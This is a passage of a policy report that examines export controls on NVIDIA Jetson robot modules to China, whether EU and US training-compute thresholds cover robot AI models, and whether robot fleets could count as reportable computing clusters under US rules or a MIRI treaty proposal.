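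The government can use the Entity List against companies it knows about. If the bureau listed Unitree, the company would lose access to Jetsons, American software and the gaming cards in its engineers' computers. Its unlisted competitors could still buy all of these.

The Commerce Department can be very slow to add a company to its export-control list. It added Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on 23 November 2026 (박, 2026, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*). NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on its own no-sale list seventeen months earlier, in June 2025, according to Huang's Senate testimony (권, 2026, *3시간 청문회에도 엔비디아 반도체 우회수출 의혹 여전*). The US Treasury had also pressed for restrictions on the company for months (The Insider, *Министерство торговли США ужесточает экспорт передовых ИИ-чипов после скандала с главой Nvidia*). Megaspeed was one of the largest buyers of NVIDIA chips in Southeast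 Asia, and a trader who sells a few hundred Jetsons a year to a drone workshop would attract much less attention.

### Would a wider control keep modules out of weapons?

EconoTimes doesn't give the officials' reasons, so the arguments for a wider control have to come from the general debate about chip exports. Scott told the hearing that national security has to come before profit, and senators from both parties attacked Huang on those grounds. The concern with robots is that the Chinese military will use American modules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that China's defence industry was stepping up research into military uses of humanoid robots, including systems that combine moving, climbing and handling objects.

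US rules already forbid unlicensed sales of Jetsons to Russia, but Russia still gets them. Evidence from Ukraine shows that the Jetson in the V2U drone was inside a Chinese company's computer. If fewer modules went to China, Russian buyers would have fewer sellers to choose from. A rule that covered only military customers wouldn't have this effect, because the first buyer in China may be a legitimate civilian business.

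The objection is that small sales are very hard to police. Huang, who has the most obvious interest in making this objection, told senators that NVIDIA has no system for tracing the end user once its chips are inside a computer, according to 권. In Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), he attributes the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". He also described NVIDIA's attempt to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, where the chips sat in boxes for weeks or months and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let inspectors see all of them. Megaspeed was one large customer with a known address, whereas Jetsons fit in a coat pocket and go to students, start-ups and small factories.

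Senators replied that NVIDIA should check its customers' customers too. This is reasonable for servers, which a handful of manufacturers build and sell in large orders. But for a module that costs a few hundred dollars, a thorough check could cost more than the profit on the sale.

A control can still work without stopping every sale, but it affects buyers who need many modules more than those who need few. Suppose a licence rule cut China's supply from 100,000 modules a year to 10,000, most of them smuggled and sold at three times the price. A drone maker that needed 2,000 for an army contract could outbid other buyers. Unitree, which built more than 30,000 robots in 2025, could not run its factory on what was left, and it could hardly advertise robots that contained smuggled parts. A rule meant to restrict the Chinese military would then mostly keep robots from university laboratories and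 warehouses.

Some supporters might accept that result because they want to slow the whole Chinese robot industry, not only its military customers. Justifying that broader aim requires different evidence.

### Would it protect the American lead in robot AI?

The existing controls on data-centre chips are meant to slow China's AI development, especially for military use, and to keep American companies ahead, according to the AFP report in Teleamazonas, *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The news site El Balad reports that American companies lead in advanced AI for robots, while Chinese developers are counting on their manufacturing and their access to real-world training data. A control on robot modules might slow the collection of that data by keeping capable robots off the market.

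China's dependence on foreign parts seems to make export controls on robot modules more promising. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia says in Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'* that Chinese suppliers dominate humanoid hardware, but that the country's traditional robot makers still rely on parts from the United States and elsewhere. He was not recommending export controls.

Modules are probably the wrong target for export controls. Developers train robot models in data centres, on chips whose export the United States already controls. A robot doesn't need a powerful module to record training data while a person steers it, and most of Unitree's robots don't yet run software that needs a Thor. The case for controlling modules would become stronger if large on-board models moved from trials into products, since a weak module would then limit what the robot could do.

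The dispute over whether data-centre controls have slowed Chinese AI is of limited help here. Hassett argued that any chips that reach China soon become outdated, so a leak narrows the American lead only briefly. That may be true of a race to train the largest model, where companies need thousands of the newest chips, but a drone can use older ones. The Orin modules in Russian weapons belong to an older generation than the Thor and are still good enough to recognise a propane tank. The number of chips also matters less for drones, since each needs only one Jetson. By contrast, keeping half of the H100s out of a country probably slows the training of large models there.

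### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

According to Teleamazonas, Huang and his allies in Silicon Valley argue that export restrictions hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, and President Trump has supported this argument. The argument is about both revenue and influence.

The revenue at stake in robots is probably small. Unitree spent roughly $23 million on imported materials of all kinds in 2025. NVIDIA's sales to Chinese data centres had fallen to near zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, so robots and cars now make up a larger share of its sales there. Even so, losing the robot business would hardly threaten the company. A rule that also covered cars or gaming cards would cost it far more.

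The better argument against a ban is that it would reduce American influence over Chinese robot developers. They write their software for NVIDIA's CUDA platform, and switching gets harder each year they do so. A ban would force them to switch at once, and they would have little reason to return if a later administration lifted it. Even a credible threat of a ban might persuade a company to start switching.

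Modules should also be easier to substitute than data-centre accelerators. A Chinese company that trains large models needs huge numbers of very fast chips with high-bandwidth memory, while a robot maker needs a few tens of thousands of chips with moderate performance. D-Robotics already sells a board with about the same rated performance as the Orin NX, and a ban on Orins would give it a captive market for that board.

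In the short term, the November rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to replace NVIDIA's Jetson modules. 聯合新聞網's *出口管制！美AI晶片銷陸半年近88萬顆 遭疑國安漏洞* cites a Reuters report of 19 November that Chinese designers had to pause orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below, under guidance from the chipmaker TSMC. They could in principle still order chips at 28 and 40 nanometres without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC declined to comment and said it would follow the law. A Jetson ban now would therefore hurt Chinese robot makers more than one a year earlier, because the companies that might replace NVIDIA have lost their best foundry. Those companies would have to turn to SMIC, so the ban would help SMIC win customers that had preferred TSMC.

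### Civilian and allied users

Any disruption to Unitree's supplies would also affect its many customers abroad. After a ban meant for China, a university laboratory in Europe or America could find that the next model of its developer robot runs different software.

The harm to allies depends heavily on how the control is drafted. If modules were listed in the chip entry, exporting them to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, where companies make and use a lot of industrial equipment, would require a licence. A separate entry that applied only to China would avoid this, but it would make it easier to buy modules in Singapore and send them on to China.

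A partial answer to this objection is that exports that require a licence can still be approved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that the bureau had approved exports of 879,000 advanced AI chips from NVIDIA and AMD to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to 聯合新聞網. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said that more than 30 percent of the chips sent to China went to companies that the Pentagon regards as linked to the military, including 150,000 to Tencent and 4,000 to BYD. NVIDIA replied that the exports were limited and subject to strict conditions, and that it had since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

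The figures show that the bureau can license exports in large volumes when a few big companies place the orders, and it could do the same for Unitree and BYD. But a university that wanted three Jetsons would have to go through the same procedure for a purchase of perhaps $2,000, and many sellers would turn it away. The approvals also make a strict rule for modules hard to explain, because BYD could buy thousands of data-centre accelerators but not the computer for a car.

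### The AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act, proposed by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules, according to The Standard. Its main effect would be to make it harder for a future administration to loosen the limits on advanced chips for China. It probably wouldn't give Congress more say over exports of Nvidia's current Jetson modules.

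Whether a robot module counts as an advanced chip depends on the bill's definition. If the definition refers to items under 3A090, it leaves out the T5000, because the data-centre exclusion removes that module from the entry. If it copies the performance limits without the exclusion, it covers the T5000 and T4000, along with many gaming cards. Neither version covers the Orin modules.

The bill would also have more effect on removing a Jetson control than on introducing one. The Commerce Department can already tighten the rules by itself. If it did so and the act then covered the modules, a later administration might have to go through Congress to drop the control.

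In early December 2026 the act was still a proposal, which its supporters hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials had given congressional staff their views on possible export measures in late October. A former congressional aide described NVIDIA as the act's biggest opponent, according to *英伟达“间谍门”或推动美国收紧对华AI芯片出口立法* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Russian state outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社. By 30 November NVIDIA was signalling that it could support government limits on exports of advanced chips, though it had almost no data-centre sales left to lose in China.

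## Do training-compute thresholds cover the models that run robots?

Training-compute thresholds mostly don't cover the models that run robots. The strictest duties in European law begin at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, and those in American state law at 10<sup>26</sup>. Among robot models with published estimates, the largest used a quarter of the European amount, and most used less than a fiftieth. Many come close to 10<sup>23</sup>, the level at which the European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose and requires documentation. Whether this threshold covers a particular robot model can depend on how much compute went into the model it was built on and on whether it can produce text.

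These duties fall on the developer of a model, so a robot maker doesn't come under them by buying a faster module.

### The thresholds and their duties

| Rule | Threshold | Who has duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | The provider that places the model on the EU market | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data | In application since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
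| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The same | Also notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The same |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The developer, with extra duties if its revenue exceeds $500 million | A transparency report and incident reports; for large developers, also a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
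| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Large developers | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Companies developing such models | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is in the AI Act itself. The Act presumes that a model above it matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, which can be before training begins. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic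 risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The 10<sup>23</sup> threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It is roughly the compute that developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Under the guidelines, which are not binding, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still be general-purpose.

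The Act also covers models that enter the EU inside a machine. If a company outside the EU builds a general-purpose model into a robot and the robot goes on sale in Germany, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market. The model's developer is its provider, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the company that sells the robot becomes the provider. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so copies in robots already in use are not permanently exempt.

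Many robot models are open, which further reduces their developers' duties. Below the systemic-risk level, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

California's law targets much larger dangers than a robot normally poses. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The revoked federal order had a similar focus on national security, but it also set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A future government could follow that precedent and set a lower threshold for robots.

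### How much compute robot models take

*GR00T N1*, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, is a useful example because the developers published the computing time. According to *GR00T N1* (2025), pretraining the version with 2 billion parameters took roughly 50,000 hours on H100 chips. The training compute follows in three steps:

1. Convert the time to seconds. 50,000 hours × 3,600 = 1.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> chip-seconds.
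2. Estimate the useful rate. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, the rate is about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s.
3. Multiply. 1.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

This is about 1/140 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/1,400 of the American ones. NVIDIA used up to 1,024 chips for a single model, and the whole run would have taken two days on that many chips.

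The Commission recommends the same method, but its examples assume that training achieves 50 percent of the peak rate, which would give 9 × 10<sup>22</sup>. It accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so a developer of such a model couldn't be sure from this figure whether the model was above or below the general-purpose threshold. Unlike the TPP score for chips, the Commission's method counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

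The calculation leaves out the compute used to train the pretrained parts of the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes this compute in its estimates for 26 robot manipulation models up to mid-2025. Epoch counts all the training received by any parameters that affect the robot's actions, which doubles the figure for GR00T N1.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Times below 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>23</sup>? |
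|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-SayCan | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 | Yes |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 18 | Yes |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 91 | Yes, narrowly |
| π0 | October 2024 | 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 164 | No |
| Helix | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 114 | No, narrowly |
| GR00T N1 | March 2025 | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 71 | Yes, narrowly |
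| GR00T N1.5 | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 17 | Yes |
| Cosmos-Predict1-7B, fine-tuned for robots | June 2025 | 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7 | Yes |

None of the 26 models reaches 10<sup>25</sup>, and nine exceed 10<sup>23</sup>. But Epoch left out models whose compute it couldn't estimate, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Google built that model on Gemini 2.0, one of its large general models, so it is a more likely candidate for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold than any model in the table.

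Epoch's trend line for the training compute of leading robot models rises about 4.5-fold a year, slightly more slowly than its line for frontier models. In August 2025, the robot line was about a hundred times lower. If robot models had followed their line, the largest would have passed 10<sup>25</sup> in about the summer of 2026 and would pass 10<sup>26</sup> in early 2028. This projection is unreliable because the line's slope comes largely from the tiny models of 2018 to 2021, and the record has not risen since 2022. PaLM-SayCan, which holds the record, was an outlier that used an existing language model unchanged to plan a robot's tasks.

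Papers published in 2026 don't suggest a sudden jump in training compute. The final 3-billion-parameter model in *LAP* (2026) took about 50 hours to train on 64 of Google's TPU v6e chips. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak rate, that is about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, not counting any pretrained base. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that most robot models of 2025 and 2026 have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and that a new group has fewer than 1 billion. Developers have instead increased the amount of robot data, from about 10,000 hours for π0 to 20,000 for the newer LingBot-VLA.

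The robot's own hardware helps keep these numbers down. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, points out that robot developers have to establish what the robot can run and then build a model that fits, whereas chatbot developers train a model and then find the hardware to run it.

The Commission approximates a language model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is more than six times the 36 trillion that the Commission gives for two small language models with unusually long training. A model small enough for fast control on a robot is therefore unlikely to cross the threshold by ordinary training.

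A slower on-board model could cross the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach it if trained on 24 trillion tokens. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 35 gigabytes, which fits easily into the 128 gigabytes of memory on a Jetson T5000. The module would need about 0.13 seconds to read the model from memory for each token it produced, so the model could plan tasks but would be too slow for motor control.

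### Robot models built on other models

Few developers train a robot model from scratch. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts with a pretrained foundation model. The law therefore has to specify whether the compute used for pretraining counts toward the threshold, and which company is responsible for complying.

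The earlier training counts toward the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, because the Commission's guidelines tell developers to include the compute used to train any existing parameters they build into a model. For the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold, the guidelines use a narrower measure, the compute that "directly" contributed to updating the model's parameters. The earlier training probably counts here too, since it updated many of the same parameters. GR00T N1 exceeds 10<sup>23</sup> only if the base model's training is included.

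The Commission normally treats a company that trains someone else's general-purpose model further as the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification, so it has to document its changes and new training data but not the whole model.

*FineVLA* (2026) describes a modification of Qwen3.5, an unusually large open model with 397 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers trained it to describe step by step what a robot is doing in a video, which took about 40 hours on 256 H200 chips. Since an H200 performs arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, the modification used about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

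The compute used in the original training is harder to establish. The model's full name indicates that it uses 17 billion parameters at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the original training took about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The modification would then have added only 0.4 percent, far less than a third.

If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed number instead. For a model without systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The same 40-hour modification would then use almost half the limit, and a run of about 90 hours would exceed it. A robot company therefore has good reason to ask its supplier for the original figure.

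The one-third rule can have odd results for small models. Epoch's total for GR00T N1 is about twice what NVIDIA's published computing time suggests, so about half of the compute seems to have gone into the robot training. If a separate company had done that training on someone else's base model, it would have used about as much compute as the original training, well over the one-third limit. For GR00T N1.5, Epoch estimates that the robot training took about 10<sup>23</sup> of the total 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or about 21 percent of the earlier compute. The same company would have stayed under the limit there, even though it used more compute than for N1. The Commission chose a relative limit because modifying a larger model with the same data takes more compute, but this also makes the limit easiest to exceed with base models trained with the least compute.

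By contrast, a robot company that starts with a frontier model could in practice adapt it extensively without becoming its provider. For a base model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 33 times the largest robot-specific training effort that Epoch had found by mid-2025. The original developer would keep its duties for the original model, although it might know little about the robot.

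The result is different if the frontier developer adapts its own model, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's life. If Gemini 2.0 is a systemic-risk model, Google's duties for it also cover any robot version that Google trains from it. A start-up that did the same robot training on another company's model would have none of these duties.

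### Distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". It suits robots because the student can fit on a module and still learn some of what the teacher can do. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers don't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, but they must count the operations the teacher performed to generate the student's training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. The count includes operations that generated outputs the developers later discarded.

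Suppose a company has a teacher model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The company generates 1 trillion tokens with the teacher and trains a student model with 3 billion parameters on them. By the Commission's approximation, training the student takes 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the training data adds 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, more than twenty times the compute used to train the student.

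The student still falls below both EU thresholds. Its cumulative total, including the teacher's work, is one twenty-fourth of 10<sup>25</sup>. That total is above 10<sup>23</sup>, but the lower threshold uses a narrower measure that, on a plain reading, leaves out data generation and counts only the 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A robot could therefore carry a model with abilities learned from a frontier system, and its developer would have no duties under either threshold unless the Commission made an exception.

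California law is no stricter on this. SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the original training compute but has no separate rule for distillation. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 did cover a model distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's, so a developer would need to check whether the final text still has this rule. Even if it does, $5 million is a lot for a small robot model. At $2 an hour, it would pay for 2.5 million hours on an H100, fifty times what NVIDIA used to pretrain GR00T N1.

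### Models that output only actions

A robot model that produces only movements doesn't meet the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, however much compute was used to train it. The criterion requires the model to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP include one that plays chess or video games and one that models weather or physical systems. A model that turns camera images into joint movements resembles the game-playing model.

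Many robot models are harder to classify because they produce text as an intermediate step. *Vision-Language-Action Models* lists Hi Robot, which breaks an instruction into smaller written tasks for a second model to carry out, and NaVILA, which produces movement commands in language. According to Rivière and Denain, the humanoid maker 1X instead derives its robots' actions from a pretrained video generator. If that generator accepts text prompts and took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, it meets the criterion directly.

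The classification therefore depends partly on design. A developer could remove the text output from a finished model without changing how the robot moves. The developer could then argue more convincingly that the version on the robot was not general-purpose, although the company that trained the base model would keep its own duties.

The Commission could still decide that an action-only model was general-purpose because it performed a wide range of distinct tasks competently. That would be hard to argue today, because Rivière and Denain found that developers had rarely shown robots coping with new objects, places and tasks without more training. Physical Intelligence's models, which can fold laundry and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, were an exception. If a later model could do most household jobs, it would seem strange to call it narrow just because it couldn't generate text.

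### Robots that call a frontier model

A robot can also use a large model over the network, in which case the thresholds may well cover part of its software. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models in this way, and Elon Musk has described xAI's Grok as the future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus robots, according to Rivière and Denain. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that helps robots reason about their surroundings, for example by reading a pressure gauge. Drew reports in *Google's New Model Makes Robotic Brains Slightly Smarter* that Boston Dynamics, which has an agreement to use Gemini in its humanoids, showed its robot dogs reading a thermometer with the new model.

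If the remote model is above a threshold, its developer has the duties that come with it, and a robot maker doesn't take them on by querying the model. The developer has to assess the model's systemic risks, which may include its use in machines, but doesn't have to test each robot that connects to it. The smaller model that moves the robot's arms and legs usually runs on the robot itself and is below the thresholds.

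A regulator has more influence over robots already in use through their network connection than through the compute threshold. A developer that finds a serious problem in a model running on its own servers can correct the model or cut off access for every connected robot at once. A copy of the model on the robot keeps working until somebody updates it, and a drone without a radio link might never receive the update.

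### Is compute a reasonable measure of risk?

The Commission describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. It prefers compute to the alternatives because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and because one number combines the size of the model with the amount of data. Developers can also estimate it before training, when there is no finished model to test. The Commission uses the threshold as a first filter to pick out the few models to examine, and arguments about exceptions come later.

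On this view, it isn't a fault that training-compute thresholds miss robot models. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and a warehouse robot that drops a box is a different kind of problem. In *Part III* of a series on security features for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar argument about hardware. They expect that some people would still get small amounts of computing power outside an international monitoring system, but that the system could govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of major security risks. They discuss military machines as a separate application.

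Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that the frontier needs special attention but thinks that compute thresholds for models are a poor way to identify it. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Ball also argues that many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main run. He would instead regulate frontier companies, including all the models they develop.

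Regulation that targets companies would cover a small robot model from Google, but not a similar one from a specialist such as Physical Intelligence. Ball doesn't see this as a gap. He leaves robots, drones and self-driving cars out of his proposal because he tentatively concludes that existing law can deal with them.

Another criticism is that the final training run uses only a small part of the computing that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI compared three AI companies, two of them Chinese, and found that final runs accounted for a minority of research computing at each. The *LAP* project is an extreme case in robotics. Its pretraining experiments, which included copies of competing models, took more than 4,000 hours on the 64 chips, 80 times as long as the final run. The Commission does not count experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. This is sensible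 if the threshold is meant to describe the finished model, but it makes the total a poor measure of how much effort a company is putting into robots.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), an analysis of 327 research papers, found that robot models perform better with more data, more parameters and more compute. But training compute can be a misleading way to compare models from different years. By Epoch's count, RT-2 took about nine times as much compute to train as π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model from two years later (5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> against 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP). A regulator that ranked the two by training compute would put RT-2 first, even though it mostly picked up and moved single objects, while π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

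This is probably because most of RT-2's total comes from training on text and images. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models are already good enough at understanding commands and recognising objects, so a bigger one doesn't usually make a better robot. Epoch considers the shortage of robot data a bigger limit than compute. It also notes that many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that already train far larger models of other kinds. If the data shortage eased, those laboratories could very quickly increase the compute used for robot models, and the existing thresholds would then start to cover those models without any change in the law.

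Lowering the thresholds now would be a poor substitute. A threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would extend California's law to language models smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, and would still miss π0. A separate threshold for models trained on robot data, like the one for biological data in the 2023 order, would avoid covering old chatbots, but it would have to be extremely low to cover every model that can control a robot. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes VLA-Adapter, a robot model that trains in eight hours on a single consumer graphics card. Excluding the compute used to pretrain its base model, that takes on the order of 10<sup>18</sup> operations, one ten-millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

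No training-compute threshold would have singled out the Russian Molniya drones that selected a petrol station's propane tanks as their target. Recognising a few types of object requires only a small model, and the AI Act doesn't apply to purely military systems anyway. The danger came from the explosives and from the decision to let the drone select its own aim point, neither of which affects the model's training compute.

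## Could a fleet of robots add up to a reportable computing cluster?

A large robot fleet can contain as much computing power as a data centre, but it would not be a reportable cluster under any definition that the US government has used. Those definitions apply only to machines that share a building, a very fast network or a limited volume of space. A treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, defines a cluster much more broadly, and eleven robots in one building could qualify.

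Robots would also be bad at training a large model together, because an ordinary internet connection is tens of thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a server. They are better suited to collecting data and running trained models, and most cluster rules cover neither activity.

### How US rules define a cluster

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain very large models. By default, a model counted if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and the customer trained it on a large enough cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The cluster's machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by a network of over 100 gigabits a second, and together have a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations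 a second. The order also required owners to report clusters that met this definition.

Robots meet neither the location condition nor the network condition. They work in factories, which are not data centres, or are spread across many homes rather than housed at a single site. Even a rack of bare Jetson T5000 modules would narrowly fail the network condition, which requires more than 100 gigabits a second, because each module's four Ethernet connections add up to exactly 100.

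In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold, specified that this figure excludes sparsity, and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The export rules contain an older definition, that of a "supercomputer", which still matters because exporters need a licence for many items if they know the items are for one in China. A supercomputer is a system that performs at least 100 petaflops (10<sup>17</sup> operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube with sides of about 10.6 metres. A T5000 performs about 8 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so it would take 25,000 of them to reach 200 petaflops. If each robot took up a cubic metre, fewer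 than 1,200 would fit in the space, too few to meet the definition. But 25,000 bare modules would fit easily on shelves, so a company could in principle build a supercomputer from those.

These conditions exist because chips that can't exchange data quickly are of little use for training a large model, but they also make a definition harder to apply. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for pausing large training runs worldwide. They agree that link speed matters for large distributed clusters, but they consider it too complex and variable to be the main trigger and prefer FLOP or FLOP/s. If a regulator counted only FLOP/s, a scattered fleet of robots could meet the definition of a cluster even if the links between them were too slow for training a large model.

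If a fleet did count as a cluster, it would be unclear who had to report it. The 2023 order required a report from whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster. A robotaxi company possesses its whole fleet, but a company that has sold its robots to 10,000 households no longer possesses them, even if it can still change their software overnight.

### MIRI's limit of 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted for MIRI, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and put groups of AI chips under international monitoring if their combined computing capacity exceeds that of 16 H100 data-centre chips (16 H100-equivalents). A group above this limit is a "covered chip cluster" if the chips are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25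 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

The treaty's limit is the total processing performance (TPP) of 16 H100s, which it gives as 253,184. A T5000 has a TPP of 4,140, so it takes 62 of them to exceed the limit.

The treaty also has a memory limit, which robots reach much sooner. The limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of sixteen H100s. A T5000 has 128 gigabytes, so ten modules equal the limit and eleven exceed it. The T5000's processor and GPU share this memory, and the draft doesn't say how to count shared memory. If all of it counts, a factory with eleven Thor-based humanoids has a covered chip cluster.

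This is probably unintended. The draft's examples of covered clusters are all data-centre equipment, such as three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because individuals rarely own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They included the memory limit to prevent illicit distributed training, but H100s have little memory relative to their speed. The T5000 has a lot of memory and modest speed, so a memory limit based on the H100 overstates the threat it poses.

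For a factory, this would mean that its country had to make sure the robots were in a facility that was declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors could visit. Every planned transfer of AI chips, even within a country, would need 14 days' notice and the body's approval. The draft's exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles apply to the limits on training, not to the rules on where chips may be.

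The phrase about performing workloads together matters most for scattered machines, because it has no condition about distance or speed. If 62 household robots trained a model together over the internet, they would be a covered cluster even though each was in a different home. The phrase isn't limited to training either, so warehouse robots that share a map and divide up jobs might also count as performing a workload together.

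Read literally, the bandwidth condition could also cover scattered robots. It refers to the sum of the bandwidth between machines, and 62 robots with one-gigabit connections have 62 gigabits between them. Scher and colleagues evidently didn't intend this, since they say they chose 25 gigabits to exceed the speed of an internet connection outside a data centre.

Scher and colleagues also expect that any fixed limit would need to be lowered over time. They use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Today, 62 robots would exceed the limit. If it fell at the same rate, 21 would exceed it after one year, 7 after two, and a single T5000 after four. They want to restrict research on algorithms partly to avoid this outcome, because they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider such monitoring undesirable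 in any case.

The table compares the size limits alone, ignoring the conditions on location and networks.

| Definition | Size limit | T5000s needed | Can it cover robots in separate buildings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | about 386,000 | No |
| 2024 proposed rule (never final) | more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | about 386,000 | No, because of the network speed |
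| Export rules, "supercomputer" | 200 petaflops at 32 bits | about 25,000 | No |
| MIRI treaty, computing power | more than 16 H100-equivalents | 62 | Yes, if they work together |
| MIRI treaty, memory | more than 1,280 GB | 11 | Yes, if they work together |

### How much computing a fleet has

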